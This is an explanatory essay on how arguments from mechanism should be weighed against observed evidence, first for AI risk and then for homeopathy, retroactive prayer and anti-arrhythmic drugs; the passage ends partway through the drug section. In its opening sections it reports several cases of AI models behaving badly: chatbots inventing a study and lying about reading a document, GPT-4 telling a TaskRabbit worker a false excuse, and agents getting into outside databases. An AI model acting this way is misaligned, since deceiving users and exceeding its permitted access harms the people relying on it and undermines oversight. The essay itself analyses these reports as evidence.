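# When arguments from mechanism should outweigh observed behaviour in debates on AI risk

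## What an argument from mechanism claims, and how to weigh it against an observation

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that search the web, write code and operate other programs. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text. Many people conclude from this that a language model cannot plan, deceive or pursue anything. Others point to recorded behaviour that looks like planning or deception. So some readers take an alarming test result as a warning, while others think it has been misread. People in medicine have argued for decades over similar conflicts between mechanism and observation. Some trials have favoured homeopathic remedies that, according to basic chemistry, should do nothing. Doctors have also prescribed heart-rhythm drugs that had a plausible mechanism but turned out to increase deaths.

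A simple AI example comes from January 2023. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, asked ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and said it had found 9% more citations for tweeted articles. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) describes searching for the study for 20 minutes and then asking an editor at *Science*, who had not heard of it either. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it apologized for a mistake and said it could not find any such study. Davis granted that ChatGPT works much like a phone's autocomplete, so everything it writes is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk that is indifferent to truth. But he thought the admission turned the bullshit into a lie. A reader, Teresa Kubacka, replied under the article that ChatGPT "doesn't have a notion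 of truth, so it cannot lie". On her account, the program had picked up that texts of that type often refer to this association, and so it generated such a reference.

The argument has continued as models have improved. *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025) describes a user who asked a newer OpenAI model whether it could read the comments in a Word file. The model said yes, but its edits were about dogs and the comments were about a cat. When the user objected, it admitted lying. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into outside databases, Higgins wrote in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that AI cannot think for itself or act independently, and that people wrongly credit it with a capacity for deceit. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) repeats an Associated Press warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want,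 or understand".

### Four terms

Kubacka's reply is an argument from mechanism, an inference from how people built or trained a thing to what it can, cannot or will do. It is a matter of record that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to produce likely text. But the training task doesn't establish the further claim that the finished network contains nothing that tracks whether a statement is true. That claim is about the inside of the network, so evidence of mechanism would bear on it, meaning measurements of what happens inside the thing, such as a physiological study or an experiment on a model's internal activity. Kubacka offered none. Because people use the word "mechanism" for both the inference and the measurements, the inference can seem to have an authority that only the measurements would give it.

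An anomaly is an observation that should not occur if an accepted argument from mechanism is right. The invented study is a poor example. We would expect a program that generates plausible text without regard to truth to invent references, so Kubacka's view fits the observation at least as well as Davis's does. The two agree on almost everything that happened, but differ over whether to call it lying. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argues that "lie" is the better warning for new users, whatever it implies about intent. That may be right, but it does not settle the factual question. To weigh evidence, one has to describe the disputed capacity so that some possible observation would count for or against it.

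The fourth term, artefact, means a result that comes from how researchers set up, read or reported a study rather than from the thing they meant to show. A famous story about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably contains one. As the historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on television, GPT-4 failed to solve a captcha (the puzzle websites use to keep out robots), went to the hiring site TaskRabbit, and told a suspicious worker that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this version with the transcripts. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown. They also stepped in with a reminder when the model lost track of the task. OpenAI left all this out of its published account.

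The story is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-4 thought up a scheme to recruit a human. It is better evidence that GPT-4 would invent a false excuse for a suspicious human, because none of the prompts that Quanta Magazine quotes mentions bad eyesight. Whether something is an artefact depends on the claim at issue. The essay responds to the second claim too, arguing that poor sight is a statistically likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to be unable to solve a captcha, and that the program produces likely words. This is another argument from mechanism, and treating such a description as a refutation is what philosophers call the redescription fallacy.

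Researchers who test a model's abilities worry about another artefact. If the exam questions were in the training text, the model can score well by reproducing the answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect this to a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult human, but only by looking up each reply in an enormous store prepared by programmers. Most philosophers deny that such a "Blockhead" would be intelligent, so behaviour alone does not settle every question about a system. Millière and Buckner treat the Blockhead reading of language models as a null hypothesis, a default that evidence may overturn. They argue that the evidence does overturn it, since the models also blend learned patterns into novel output. An argument from mechanism is useful here because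 it supplies a rival explanation definite enough to test.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A forward pass is one run of the network over the tokens so far. During the pass, self-attention gives some parts of the text more weight than others, which helps the network connect "it" with the noun it stands for. The pass produces a probability for every possible next token, not text.

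A second step, sampling, picks one token from these probabilities. The operator can have the program always take the most probable token, or draw at random, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more frequent. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

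P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula describes the form of the output but doesn't specify what the network computes to produce each factor. It therefore doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that the model represents nothing beyond the next word. For example, a network that has to predict the next move in the written record of a chess game will probably do better if it internally tracks the state of the board.

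Next-token prediction is the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of existing text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty over a very large body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that a model does not keep learning from its conversations, although a product may store notes and feed them back in as text.

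In post-training, which comes next, developers train the network further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers or completed tasks and makes high-scoring sequences of tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning there may be no existing text to predict, and developers reward what worked. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter to a neutral core. Outside groups trained away many of the refusals on political topics in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, and its reasoning ability survived.

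Two further features let a model do more than one forward pass allows. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before it answers, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Developers can also connect the model to tools. A surrounding program treats certain outputs as commands (search this database, run this code), carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces its next command. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

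"It only predicts the next word" is therefore accurate about a single forward pass, incomplete about training, and a poor guide to the whole system. Lin draws roughly this conclusion and also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring beliefs or desires from fluent performance. Neither the slogan nor the warning provides a way to judge how much an observation should change the view of someone who found the argument from mechanism convincing.

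### Prior odds and the Bayes factor

Probability theory has a rule for this. Let C be the claim that a model has some capacity, and let E be a report that seems to show it. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

P(C | E) / P(not-C | E) = [P(C) / P(not-C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the new observation. The second is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, correspond to a probability of 20%.

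ChatGPT's apology to Davis illustrates a Bayes factor of about 1. If ChatGPT had some internal record that the study was invented, it would be likely to apologise when he challenged it. But an apology is also likely without such a record because, as one commenter under Davis's article observed, the training text contains many cases in which somebody disputes a study and its author apologises. If the probability of an apology is 0.9 either way, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.9, and the apology should not change our estimate of whether ChatGPT had the record. Another commenter, Natan Slifkin, had asked ChatGPT whether it had made up several papers that he could not trace, and it flatly denied doing so.

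The rule also distinguishes fitting an observation from predicting it. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, concedes that two descriptions fit the facts of a recent break-in by OpenAI's agents: the agents decided to work together, or training had conditioned some algorithms to take certain actions. He prefers the human-like description because it led people to expect coordinated agents years in advance, whereas those who think of "stochastic parrots" (programs that stitch words together without meaning) need a new explanation for each instance of cooperation. The form of this reasoning is sound, because a view that fits every possible behaviour equally well gives each one a low probability, and so gains little support when one of them occurs. His evidence is weaker, since he chose his successful predictions after the event, and nobody can compute a Bayes factor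 from a list of successes. Statisticians can at least put a bound on the Bayes factor for clinical trials, but for reports about AI it is usually a rough judgement.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

An argument from mechanism affects the conclusion through the prior odds. If a critic means "cannot" literally, then P(C) is zero, so the prior odds are zero and stay zero whatever the Bayes factor is, and no experiment could change the critic's mind. It seems wrong to give any argument about a complicated machine that much weight.

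Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the correction. They were writing about physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth, for which experts had calculated minute probabilities of disaster. Such a calculation, they point out, gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that matters, one has to add the case in which it is not. For a capacity C:

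P(C) = P(C | sound) P(sound) + P(C | unsound) P(unsound)

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. This contribution remains even when an argument concludes that something is impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Whatever the exact chance of a mistake in the reasoning, it must be vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

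Ord and colleagues collect some indications of how often arguments that look good are unsound. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results had errors. The chance of error also grows with the length of an argument. One safety analysis for an American collider needed about 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, far above the analysis's own estimate of the risk.

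"Probing the Improbable" sorts the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation can contain a mistake. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected the reactions of lithium-7 and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The background theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The argument that a next-word predictor cannot deceive can fail in the same ways. It may rest on a mistaken theory of what a network can learn from prediction, or on a model that treats the product as a bare predictor and leaves out its post-training and tools.

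Accepting that any argument might be flawed doesn't commit everyone to giving telepathy a few per cent, because P(C | unsound) can itself be tiny. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, by noting that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world. Deception by language models is more plausible. Their training text comes from people, who often deceive one another in writing, and a network that predicts people's words well might well pick up the pattern. So if the argument against the capacity fails, the capacity is not far-fetched. This second probability, P(C | unsound), is the harder one to estimate, and much of the real disagreement about AI is probably over its value.

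The same correction applies when an argument from mechanism makes an outcome almost certain. A chance that the argument is unsound lowers the probability of the outcome. Ord and colleagues also note that a second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first.

### What artefacts do to a report

The other correction concerns the Bayes factor, P(E | C) / P(E | not-C). Its denominator is the artefact rate, the probability that a report of the capacity would appear even though the capacity is absent. Since P(E | C) cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the artefact rate. If one test in ten would produce a striking transcript from a model without the capacity, then a transcript, however striking, can multiply the odds that the capacity is present by at most ten.

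Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument from mechanism would make the chance that a capacity exists one in a million if the argument were sound. The argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case the capacity would be 20% likely. The prior probability of the capacity is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so changing one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the prior. Researchers then report observing the capacity. The probability of such a report is 0.8 if the capacity exists and 0.1, through artefact, if it does not. The Bayes factor is therefore 8, which raises the odds from 1 in 99 to 8 in 99 and the probability of the capacity to about 7%. Controls that cut the artefact rate to 0.005 would have raised the Bayes factor to 160 and the probability to about 62%.

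| | Capacity exists, if the argument is certainly sound | Capacity exists, allowing for unsoundness | Argument is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 in a million | 1% | 5% |
| After a report, artefact rate 0.1 | 8 in a million | 7% | 11% |
| After a report, artefact rate 0.005 | 160 in a million | 62% | 63% |

The last column applies the same rule to the soundness of the argument instead of the existence of the capacity. If the argument is sound, the well-controlled report can hardly arise except as an artefact, so its probability is about 0.005. If the argument is unsound, there is a 20% chance that the capacity exists, and the probability of the report is about 0.164. The report is therefore some 33 times more probable if the argument is unsound, which raises the chance of unsoundness from 5% to 63%. Strong contrary evidence thus lowers confidence in the argument as well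 as raising the probability of the capacity. A person who accepts the report and still gives the argument a 95% chance of being sound is inconsistent. The poorly controlled report would require the same person to lower that figure only to 89%, and they could reasonably still think an artefact was the most likely explanation.

The result is sensitive to the least certain inputs. Somebody who gives the argument a 0.5% chance of being unsound, instead of 5%, starts from a prior of 0.1% and reaches about 14% after the well-controlled report. Further reports add evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Two of the weaker reports, with independent chances of artefact, have a combined Bayes factor of 64 and raise the 1% prior to about 39%. If both reports stem from the same leading prompt, the second adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 7%.

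## Homeopathy: positive trials against basic chemistry

The physician Samuel Hahnemann introduced homeopathy in 1796. He held that "like cures like", meaning that a substance that causes certain symptoms in healthy people will relieve the same symptoms in the sick. *Working with patients’ treatment expectations* gives the example of a caffeine-based remedy for insomnia. Hahnemann also held that diluting and shaking a remedy makes it more potent. Many placebo-controlled trials have since reported benefits from such remedies. Homeopathy is a good test of how much contrary evidence a strong argument from mechanism can withstand, because the argument that its remedies cannot work is about as strong as such arguments get.

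### What remains after thirty dilutions

A common strength is 30C. The C stands for a dilution of one part in a hundred, and the maker repeats it 30 times, which dilutes the starting substance by a factor of 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰. Chemists count molecules in moles, and a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ of them. Suppose the starting solution has one mole in a litre, which is fairly strong. The expected number of original molecules in a litre of the finished remedy is then

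6 × 10²³ / 10⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷

The expected number of molecules of the original substance falls below one at the twelfth of the thirty dilutions, and the other eighteen dilute water with water. A patient would have to take more than 10³⁶ litres, over a trillion times the volume of the Earth, to expect a single molecule of the substance. *The conclusions on the effectiveness of homeopathy highly depend on the set* (Lüdtke and Rutten, 2008) calls remedies "ultramolecular" when they are so dilute that probably not one molecule remains.

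For such a remedy to act, the water would have to keep some trace of a substance that is no longer there. The bonds between neighbouring water molecules break and re-form in about a trillionth of a second, and chemists know of no structure in the liquid that would last until the remedy was sold. The trace would also have to come from the right substance. Even very pure water contains impurities at around parts per trillion, vastly more than a 30C remedy contains of its named ingredient, and those impurities have been shaken in the same way. Makers often drip the liquid onto sugar pellets and let it dry, so the sugar would have to pick up the trace and pass it to the body. The effect would also have to get stronger as the dose got smaller.

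Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale who founded the website Science-Based Medicine, lists principles we would have to discard if homeopathy worked, including the law of mass action (which relates the rate of a chemical reaction to the concentrations of the substances in it), thermodynamics, and everything pharmacologists know about how drugs reach their targets. Other people rely on these principles constantly. For example, a laboratory that dilutes a blood sample to measure it would get wrong answers if dilution made substances more active. The argument against homeopathy is short, and each step has passed many tests by people with no interest in homeopathy.

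Even so, the prior odds should not be zero because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, the argument might be unsound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one in a thousand chance that chemists have missed something that lets water carry such a trace and, if they have, a one in a thousand chance that the trace cures people in the way Hahnemann thought. The prior odds are then about one in a million.

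### What the trials found

Reviewers often summarise placebo-controlled trials with an odds ratio, the odds of improving on the remedy divided by the odds of improving on placebo, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In 1997 Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 homeopathy trials and found a ratio of 2.45 in favour of homeopathy (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.93). *Homeopathy* (2013), a review of the meta-analyses, notes that the best studies tended to show smaller benefits. In the 26 trials that Linde's team rated as good, the ratio was 1.66, still clearly above 1. The team concluded that placebo effects could not explain the whole result, although they found no single condition for which homeopathy clearly worked.

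In 2005 Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine for similar disorders and outcomes. *Against all odds* explains that Shang's team picked the conventional trials at random from a much larger supply. In both groups, smaller and less rigorous trials reported larger benefits, which suggests bias. The team then kept only the large trials of higher quality. They defined the odds ratio the other way round, so values below 1 favour the treatment. The eight remaining homeopathy trials gave an odds ratio of 0.88 (interval 0.65 to 1.19), which is compatible with no effect, and the six remaining conventional trials gave 0.58 (interval 0.39 to 0.85).

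Lüdtke and Rutten, the latter a member of an association of Dutch homeopathic physicians, objected that this conclusion depends on what counts as a large trial. Shang's eight trials each had at least 98 patients, but there was no independent reason to choose that number. All 21 of the higher-quality homeopathy trials together gave an odds ratio of 0.76, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.99 and a p-value of 0.039. The result was significant at every threshold that admitted 14 or more trials, with one exception. A single trial of arnica for muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners contributed heavily to Shang's unfavourable figure.

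The objection is fair, but it concerns whether the result is statistically significant. The estimates ranged only from 0.71 to 1.02 as the sample-size threshold changed, and Lüdtke and Rutten concede that, from a Bayesian point of view, their figures mainly confirm Shang's.

Their breakdown by dilution matters more to the argument from chemistry. The 14 trials of ultramolecular remedies gave 0.89, with an interval of 0.71 to 1.13. Six trials of lower dilutions gave 0.34, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.74. An effect in those six wouldn't contradict chemistry, because some of the starting substance remained in the remedies. None of the six had more than 104 patients, and the benefit was no longer significant once Lüdtke and Rutten allowed for small trials' tendency to report large effects. So this set of better trials contained no clear anomaly to explain, since the remedies that should do nothing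 had no detectable effect.

Later reviews have not ended the disagreement. *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* found a small significant effect overall, but not in the three trials that it judged reliable. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* concluded from meta-analyses that homeopathy can work better than placebo, and that the quality of the evidence is at least as high as for 90% of medical interventions. Someone who knew nothing about dilution could reasonably remain undecided after reading this evidence.

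### How large an effect bias can produce

Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) assumed that homeopathy has no true effects. They called it a "null field", one in which any average benefit that trials report must come from bias. According to Erdfelder, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields*, the placebo-controlled trials in their sample showed an average benefit of 0.36 in Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes in units of standard deviation. By a standard conversion, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, between Linde's figure for the good trials and his figure for all of them. If Sigurdson and colleagues are right, randomised trials of a treatment that does nothing can show a benefit about as large as the one Linde found.

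This would be circular as a proof that homeopathy doesn't work, because it assumes so, and that assumption has to come from chemistry. But there is separate evidence that the trial literature is biased. *The body of evidence on homeopathy is rotten to the core* (Ernst, 2022) reports an audit of trial registers, where researchers are supposed to record a trial and its main outcome before starting. Since 2002, researchers had left almost 38% of registered homeopathy trials unpublished. They had never registered 53% of the published randomised trials, and a quarter of main outcomes differed from those in the register. Unregistered trials showed an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations, against 0.14 in registered ones, where the confidence interval included zero. The auditors inferred in the BMJ that researchers may have run further trials that they neither registered nor published because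 the results were disappointing.

Erdfelder and colleagues estimated what such selection could do, using a model with two unknowns, the true effect of homeopathy and the share of results that researchers publish only when they are statistically significant. They fitted it to the data of Sigurdson and colleagues and estimated a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16. The model is simple, and real publication habits are surely messier, but the estimate is close to zero even though the model doesn't assume a zero effect.

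### How far a p-value can move the odds

A useless treatment can look effective because of bias or chance. Trials usually report the role of chance as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. In *Toward evidence-based medical statistics. 1* (1999), Goodman complains that biological understanding plays little formal part in how researchers interpret p-values. He thought most doctors took p = 0.05 to mean a 95% chance that the treatment works, which is a mistake because the calculation assumes that it doesn't. In a companion paper, he recommended using the Bayes factor instead.

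He also showed how to find the most that a given p-value could possibly mean. Let z be the number of standard errors between the observed result and no effect. If there is no effect, the probability of observing z is proportional to exp(−z²/2). If the true effect is m standard errors, the probability is proportional to exp(−(z − m)²/2). The value of m that fits the data best is z itself, and this makes the second expression equal to 1. The first divided by the second can therefore never be lower than

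minimum Bayes factor = exp(−z²/2)

Goodman puts the hypothesis of no effect in the numerator, so his Bayes factor is the inverse of the one in the previous section, and smaller values favour the treatment. For p = 0.05, z is 1.96 and the minimum is about 0.15, so the result can multiply the odds that the treatment works by at most 6.8. Even this limit is generous, because nobody predicts the exact size of an effect before seeing the data. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, proposes a stricter rule of thumb for the multiplier, 1/(e × p × ln(1/p)).

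| p-value | Minimum Bayes factor (Goodman) | Largest multiplier of the odds that the treatment works | The same, by Sellke's rule | Odds of one in a million become at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1 in 147,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 28 | 8 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 225 | 53 | 1 in 4,450 |

The last column uses Goodman's figures. A p-value of 0.001 is impressive by the usual standards of medicine. It could raise the odds for a drug from even to 225 to 1 in favour. For a 30C remedy that began at one in a million, the same result would still leave odds of about 4,450 to 1 against.

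But these calculations account only for chance, which is not enough to defend the argument from chemistry. Linde's pooled result is almost ten standard errors from no effect. In Goodman's formula, it would multiply the odds by about 10²¹ and turn one in a million into near certainty. The artefact rate, which is the chance that biased trials of an inert treatment would produce a pooled result like Linde's, prevents this. If that rate is 50%, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2, however many patients the trials include. A low prior is enough to discount a few trials that were positive by chance, but discounting all 89 requires a realistic estimate of bias.

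### Is it bias to count plausibility?

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomised trials the main standard for judging treatments, gives arguments from mechanism very little weight. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, observes that its arguably dominant scheme for ranking evidence omitted them entirely. The physician Kimball Atwood, also writing for Science-Based Medicine, thinks the founders made an understandable oversight. In his view, they saw correctly that basic science cannot show that a new treatment is safe and effective, but did not foresee that doctors would soon use their methods to weigh weak trials against firmly established facts of nature, so they ignored how basic science can count against a treatment.

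Atwood invites readers to try a range of prior odds on a homeopathy trial with p = 0.04. By Goodman's formula, the same result moves odds of 8 to 1 against the remedy to about even. It moves odds of 99,999 to 1 against, which Atwood considers far too favourable to homeopathy, to about 12,000 to 1 against.

Some homeopathic physicians call this "plausibility bias". Peter Fisher, clinical director of the Royal London Hospital for Integrated Medicine, made the charge in an essay that Quackometer's *Dr Peter Fisher and "Plausibility Bias"* (2011) discusses. *Plausibility and evidence* (2013), by a group of homeopathic physicians and researchers, develops it. They argue that people draw opposite conclusions from the same trials because of their prior beliefs, and that sceptics disbelieve the results because any conceivable mechanism seems implausible to them. They add that sweeping claims of impossibility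 are unscientific, and that laboratory evidence of biological effects is growing.

They are right about impossibility. Atwood writes that if the prior probability approaches zero, no amount of confirming data from error-prone trials should persuade us. Taken literally, this means no evidence could overturn the argument from mechanism. Novella is more careful, and accepts that repeated rigorous trials could prove even the most implausible claim. Atwood later took much the same position in Science-Based Medicine's *Prior probability*, agreeing that a series of studies that consistently favour a hypothesis must raise its probability. On Goodman's figures, three independent trials with p = 0.001, if entirely free of bias, could raise odds of one in a million to about 11 to 1 in favour.

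The homeopaths also have a point about how critics read individual trials. Ernst (2026), in *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence*, says that a positive trial of an implausible treatment is more likely to be a false positive. This is true, but that conclusion already combines the prior with the trial result. A reviewer who lowers a trial's quality score because its result is implausible, and then also applies a low prior, counts the implausibility twice. It is safer to fix the quality criteria and the threshold for a large trial before looking at the results.

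The rest of the reply is weaker. It treats low prior odds as a prejudice, when they summarise many experiments other than clinical trials. It also tends to confuse having no known mechanism with conflicting with known ones. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, as Howick notes, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. Novella would accept such treatments. He considers a trial in which antibiotics cured stomach ulcers before anybody knew that bacteria were involved, and says that solid clinical data would have been enough. Nothing in chemistry or biology implied that antibiotics could not help, whereas a great deal in both implies that a 30C remedy cannot.

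Fisher's historical examples have a similar problem, because he chose ideas that turned out to be true. Quackometer quotes him as pointing out that the Copernican revolution and quantum physics once seemed highly implausible. Novella's list of failures includes phrenology and N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist believed he had discovered in 1903. Quantum physics also won acceptance through precise results that other laboratories could repeat, which homeopathy has never had.

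The laboratory evidence is the most promising part of the reply because it is evidence of mechanism. If shaken water that once held a substance reliably behaved differently from other shaken water, the prior odds should rise a good deal. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, which is sympathetic to homeopathy, describes the laboratory effects as "partially replicable". We would expect artefacts to replicate partially, so for a result that would overturn so much chemistry, partial replication does little to raise the prior odds.

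### A trial of prayer for past patients

In December 2001 the BMJ published a trial of retroactive prayer, which is even less plausible than homeopathy. For *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients*, Leibovici (2001) used the records of all 3,393 adults found to have bloodstream infections at one university hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he randomly divided the patients into two groups, and someone prayed for the recovery of one group, though by then the patients had all left the hospital or died. Mortality was 28.1% (475 of 1,691) in the prayed-for group and 30.2% (514 of 1,702) in the other (p = 0.4). The prayed-for patients had spent less time in hospital (p = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (p = 0.04). Leibovici concluded that doctors should consider such prayer for clinical use.

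The article appeared in the journal's Christmas issue, which traditionally prints research meant to amuse. Some readers missed this. A review of prayer by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, included the trial as the largest of ten and did not mention that the randomisation took place years after the illnesses. Atwood accuses evidence-based medicine of exactly this kind of oversight.

Howick argues that the trial's own flaws are enough to dismiss it, without appealing to the principle that causes do not come after their effects. The difference in deaths, the outcome that matters most, was not significant. It is unclear whether Leibovici chose the two favourable outcomes in advance, and a researcher who measures many outcomes will usually find some that differ by chance. The differences were also tiny, and small undetected biases can easily produce small differences. Howick mistakenly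 says that mortality was higher and the stay longer in the prayed-for group, while Leibovici's abstract reports the opposite on both. *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer* (Thornett, Hettiaratchy and Hemsley, 2002), a set of letters about the trial, contains conflicting accounts of the median stays. Thornett gives seven days with prayer and eight without, while Hettiaratchy and Hemsley write that the medians were the same and that a few very long stays in the group without prayer seem to have skewed the data. Correcting Howick's mistake makes the result slightly more favourable to prayer but does not affect his reasoning.

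The flaws justify not accepting that the prayer worked, but they are milder than Howick suggests. The abstract names only three main outcomes, and the probability that at least one of three would reach p = 0.01 by luck is no more than 3%. The design also rules out a common source of bias, because the patients were treated before the draw, so nobody could have given the prayed-for group better care. If this had been a trial of a new antibiotic, the sensible response would have been mild interest and a second trial. Most people are far more confident that the prayer did nothing than the trial's flaws alone would justify, and their extra confidence comes from physics.

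Leibovici replied to the letters that he had wanted to ask whether people would believe a sound-looking study of something "completely out of people's frame" of the physical world. He said critics could look for faults, and he named one himself. The lengths of a fever and a hospital stay are related, so the two favourable results are not independent. "But what if the next study sports perfect methodology and statistics?" he asked. Howick would wait for consistent effects in unbiased trials and take the hypothesis seriously if they appeared. That seems right, but it leaves open how many trials to wait for. Anyone who would require more trials for backward prayer than for an antibiotic is using an argument from mechanism to set the number.

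Michael Brownnutt, a physics student, objected in the same letters that a result should never be thrown out for being physically impossible, since physicists spend their lives hoping to disprove their best theories. They do, but they also require much stronger evidence. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when a result is five standard errors from the prediction. By Goodman's formula, such a result can multiply the odds that an effect is real by up to about 270,000, whereas Leibovici's p-value of 0.01 can multiply them by at most 28.

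### Should anyone test such treatments?

Leibovici himself thought that if the probability before a trial is infinitesimally low, the trial cannot really change it and nobody should run it. In March 2026 Ernst set out the arguments for and against such trials across alternative medicine. Money for research is limited, and trials of implausible treatments take it from better candidates. Small studies will also occasionally produce positive results that mislead the public before they fail to replicate. But if nobody tested treatments that theory rules out, observation could never correct the theory. Ernst proposes that before anyone tests a highly improbable treatment on patients, its supporters should show a compelling biochemical or physiological effect that others can reproduce.

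This seems a good rule for homeopathy. Clinical trials are noisy and can show a small benefit for many reasons even when the treatment does nothing. A laboratory comparison between a 30C remedy and plain shaken water has fewer ways to produce a false positive. It is also cheaper to repeat, and sceptics can do it themselves. The rule would not have held back the antibiotic in Novella's example, because it applies only to treatments that conflict with established science.

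Ernst's discussion leaves out one use of the existing homeopathy trials. If homeopathy has no true effects, they show how large a benefit medical researchers can report when there is none, which helps when reading trials of other treatments. No new trials are needed for this. *Clinical research on homeopathic preparations* nevertheless plans a further series of systematic reviews, condition by condition. Those reviews will have to draw largely on existing trials, and pooling those trials again cannot remove their shared errors.

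## Heart-rhythm drugs: a plausible mechanism that raised deaths

Arguments from mechanism were right about homeopathy, despite dozens of favourable trials, but they misled cardiologists in the 1980s. Cardiologists had a plausible account of how certain drugs would prevent sudden death after a heart attack, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. When researchers compared the drugs with placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

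### Why the drugs seemed bound to work

A heart attack cuts off the blood supply to part of the heart muscle. The damage can disturb the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, and many survivors have extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract before they have filled. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood and soon kills unless somebody shocks the heart. According to the registry entry for NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recover from a heart attack die within a year, and about half of those deaths are sudden.

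Frequent extra heartbeats predict death, whether or not the heart is pumping well (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at suppressing these beats. If the beats trigger fatal rhythms, suppressing them should prevent deaths.

The argument was weak because a sign that predicts death need not cause it. Doctors were using extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as an example of a sound surrogate. Trials had amply shown that lowering blood pressure reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers it. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats reduces deaths.

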